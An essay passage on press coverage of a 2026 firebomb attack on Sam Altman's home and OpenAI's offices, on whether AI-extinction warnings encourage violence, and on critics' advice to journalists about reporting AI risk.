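The most serious accusation against people who warn of extinction is that they encourage violence. A few hours before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at one of Sam Altman's two neighbouring houses in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, but nobody was hurt. According to the FBI affidavit in the *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with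 a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. The complaint calls the targets "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but Altman and OpenAI confirmed their identities (Associated Press, 2026).

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property and possessing an unregistered firearm. The state charges include attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and could lead to life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and that the district attorney was telling a "false narrative", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI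 CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to arrange a late checkout and might have helped him.

Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document that, according to the affidavit, he had apparently written. The first part, "Your Last Warning", gave the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that "if I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he must "lead by example". The title of the second part referred to "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had also apparently e-mailed a similar text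 to people at his former college that day.

### How the press reported the attack

Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the aim was to change public policy or coerce officials. The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), includes this condition. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* and Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* omit it. The Bloomberg headline also calls the suspect, Moreno-Gama, the "attacker", although no court had convicted him. International Business Times UK's headline, *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026),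 states both his guilt and his motive as fact.

| Outlet | Its version | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| FOX 11 Los Angeles | Federal authorities "are labeling" the attack domestic terrorism | They would do so if they found evidence of a political aim |
| Bloomberg Government | Missakian said his office was treating the attack as domestic terrorism | The same |
| International Business Times UK | Moreno-Gama brought a knife, a gun and ammunition | The affidavit mentions incendiary devices but no gun |
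| International Business Times UK | A gunshot two days later was a "New Murder Attempt Against Altman" | Someone fired a shot as a car passed the property, and nobody had confirmed a link |

International Business Times UK took its list of weapons from the New York Post. The Post may have had sources other than the affidavit, which gives only the facts needed to justify an arrest. The "firearm" charge doesn't confirm the weapons list, because federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. But the article's phrase "hit list" is fair for a list of names and addresses in a document that advocates killing.

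### Whether the warnings were to blame

Altman linked the attack to the way people talk about AI. He wrote that he might have underestimated "the power of words and narratives", according to LatestLY's *Molotov Cocktail Attack on Sam Altman Home*. FOX 11 Los Angeles quotes him as saying that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He could not easily blame talk of extinction in particular, because he had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

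The document is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction from AI and gave it as a reason for violence. Psychosis, if a court accepts that he had it, wouldn't rule this out, since an ill person's fears can still draw on ideas that other people are discussing. But the published excerpts don't show whose writing he had read or what changed his mind about violence. Two years earlier, he had been active on an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, though many other people used that forum without attacking anyone.

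PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the violence. Their published aims are laws and agreements, and Yudkowsky had distinguished in 2023 between government force and private attacks. Critics can fairly answer that a frightened reader may not keep to that distinction, because ordinary reasons against violence may seem weak to someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone. Campaigners who think extinction is likely can't simply stop saying so, but they can explain each time why an attack on one executive would be wrong and wouldn't stop other companies from building the same systems.

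Hostility to AI also has other sources. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. The graffiti read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". People afraid of extinction would probably not target the institute of a scientist who shares their fear. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail* reports that OpenAI locked down its office in 2025 after a threat from someone once linked to an anti-AI group, but doesn't give that person's reasons. Like the killings linked to the Zizians, the attack at Altman's home shows that a few people who fear AI may turn violent, but it doesn't show how much the warnings raise that risk.

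### What critics advise journalists to do

People who disagree about the risk of extinction often want similar changes in how journalists report it. Swoboda and colleagues ask for clearer terms and criticise both sides. They say Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them, while Bengio seems to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A reporter can ask which outcome a speaker means, and whether it would come from misuse or from a system with its own goals.

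Luccioni and LaCroix object to the word "AI" because it can refer to a mathematical method, a chatbot, an industry or a machine that may never exist. A claim about one of these may be false of another, so journalists should name the system. They also dislike descriptions of software as an autonomous agent, which can hide the people and companies responsible for it. This warning is useful, but a reporter who followed it too strictly couldn't explain the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's decisions and the agents' unplanned behaviour both mattered.

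The forecasters behind *AI 2027* wanted reporters to compare like with like and to check whose forecast they were quoting. Nirit Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to say who funds a warning, and they should apply the same rule to the investors and companies that dismiss it. Field's survey suggests also asking any "AI expert" whether they have studied the argument they are being asked to judge.

The two sides still disagree about how much coverage extinction deserves. The answer depends on how likely extinction is, so advice on wording can't settle it. Even accurate stories about extinction waste readers' time if the probability is tiny, but the subject is hardly a distraction if the probability is 10%. Reporters could therefore spend less time on whether the warnings distract people and more on the arguments for and against them.
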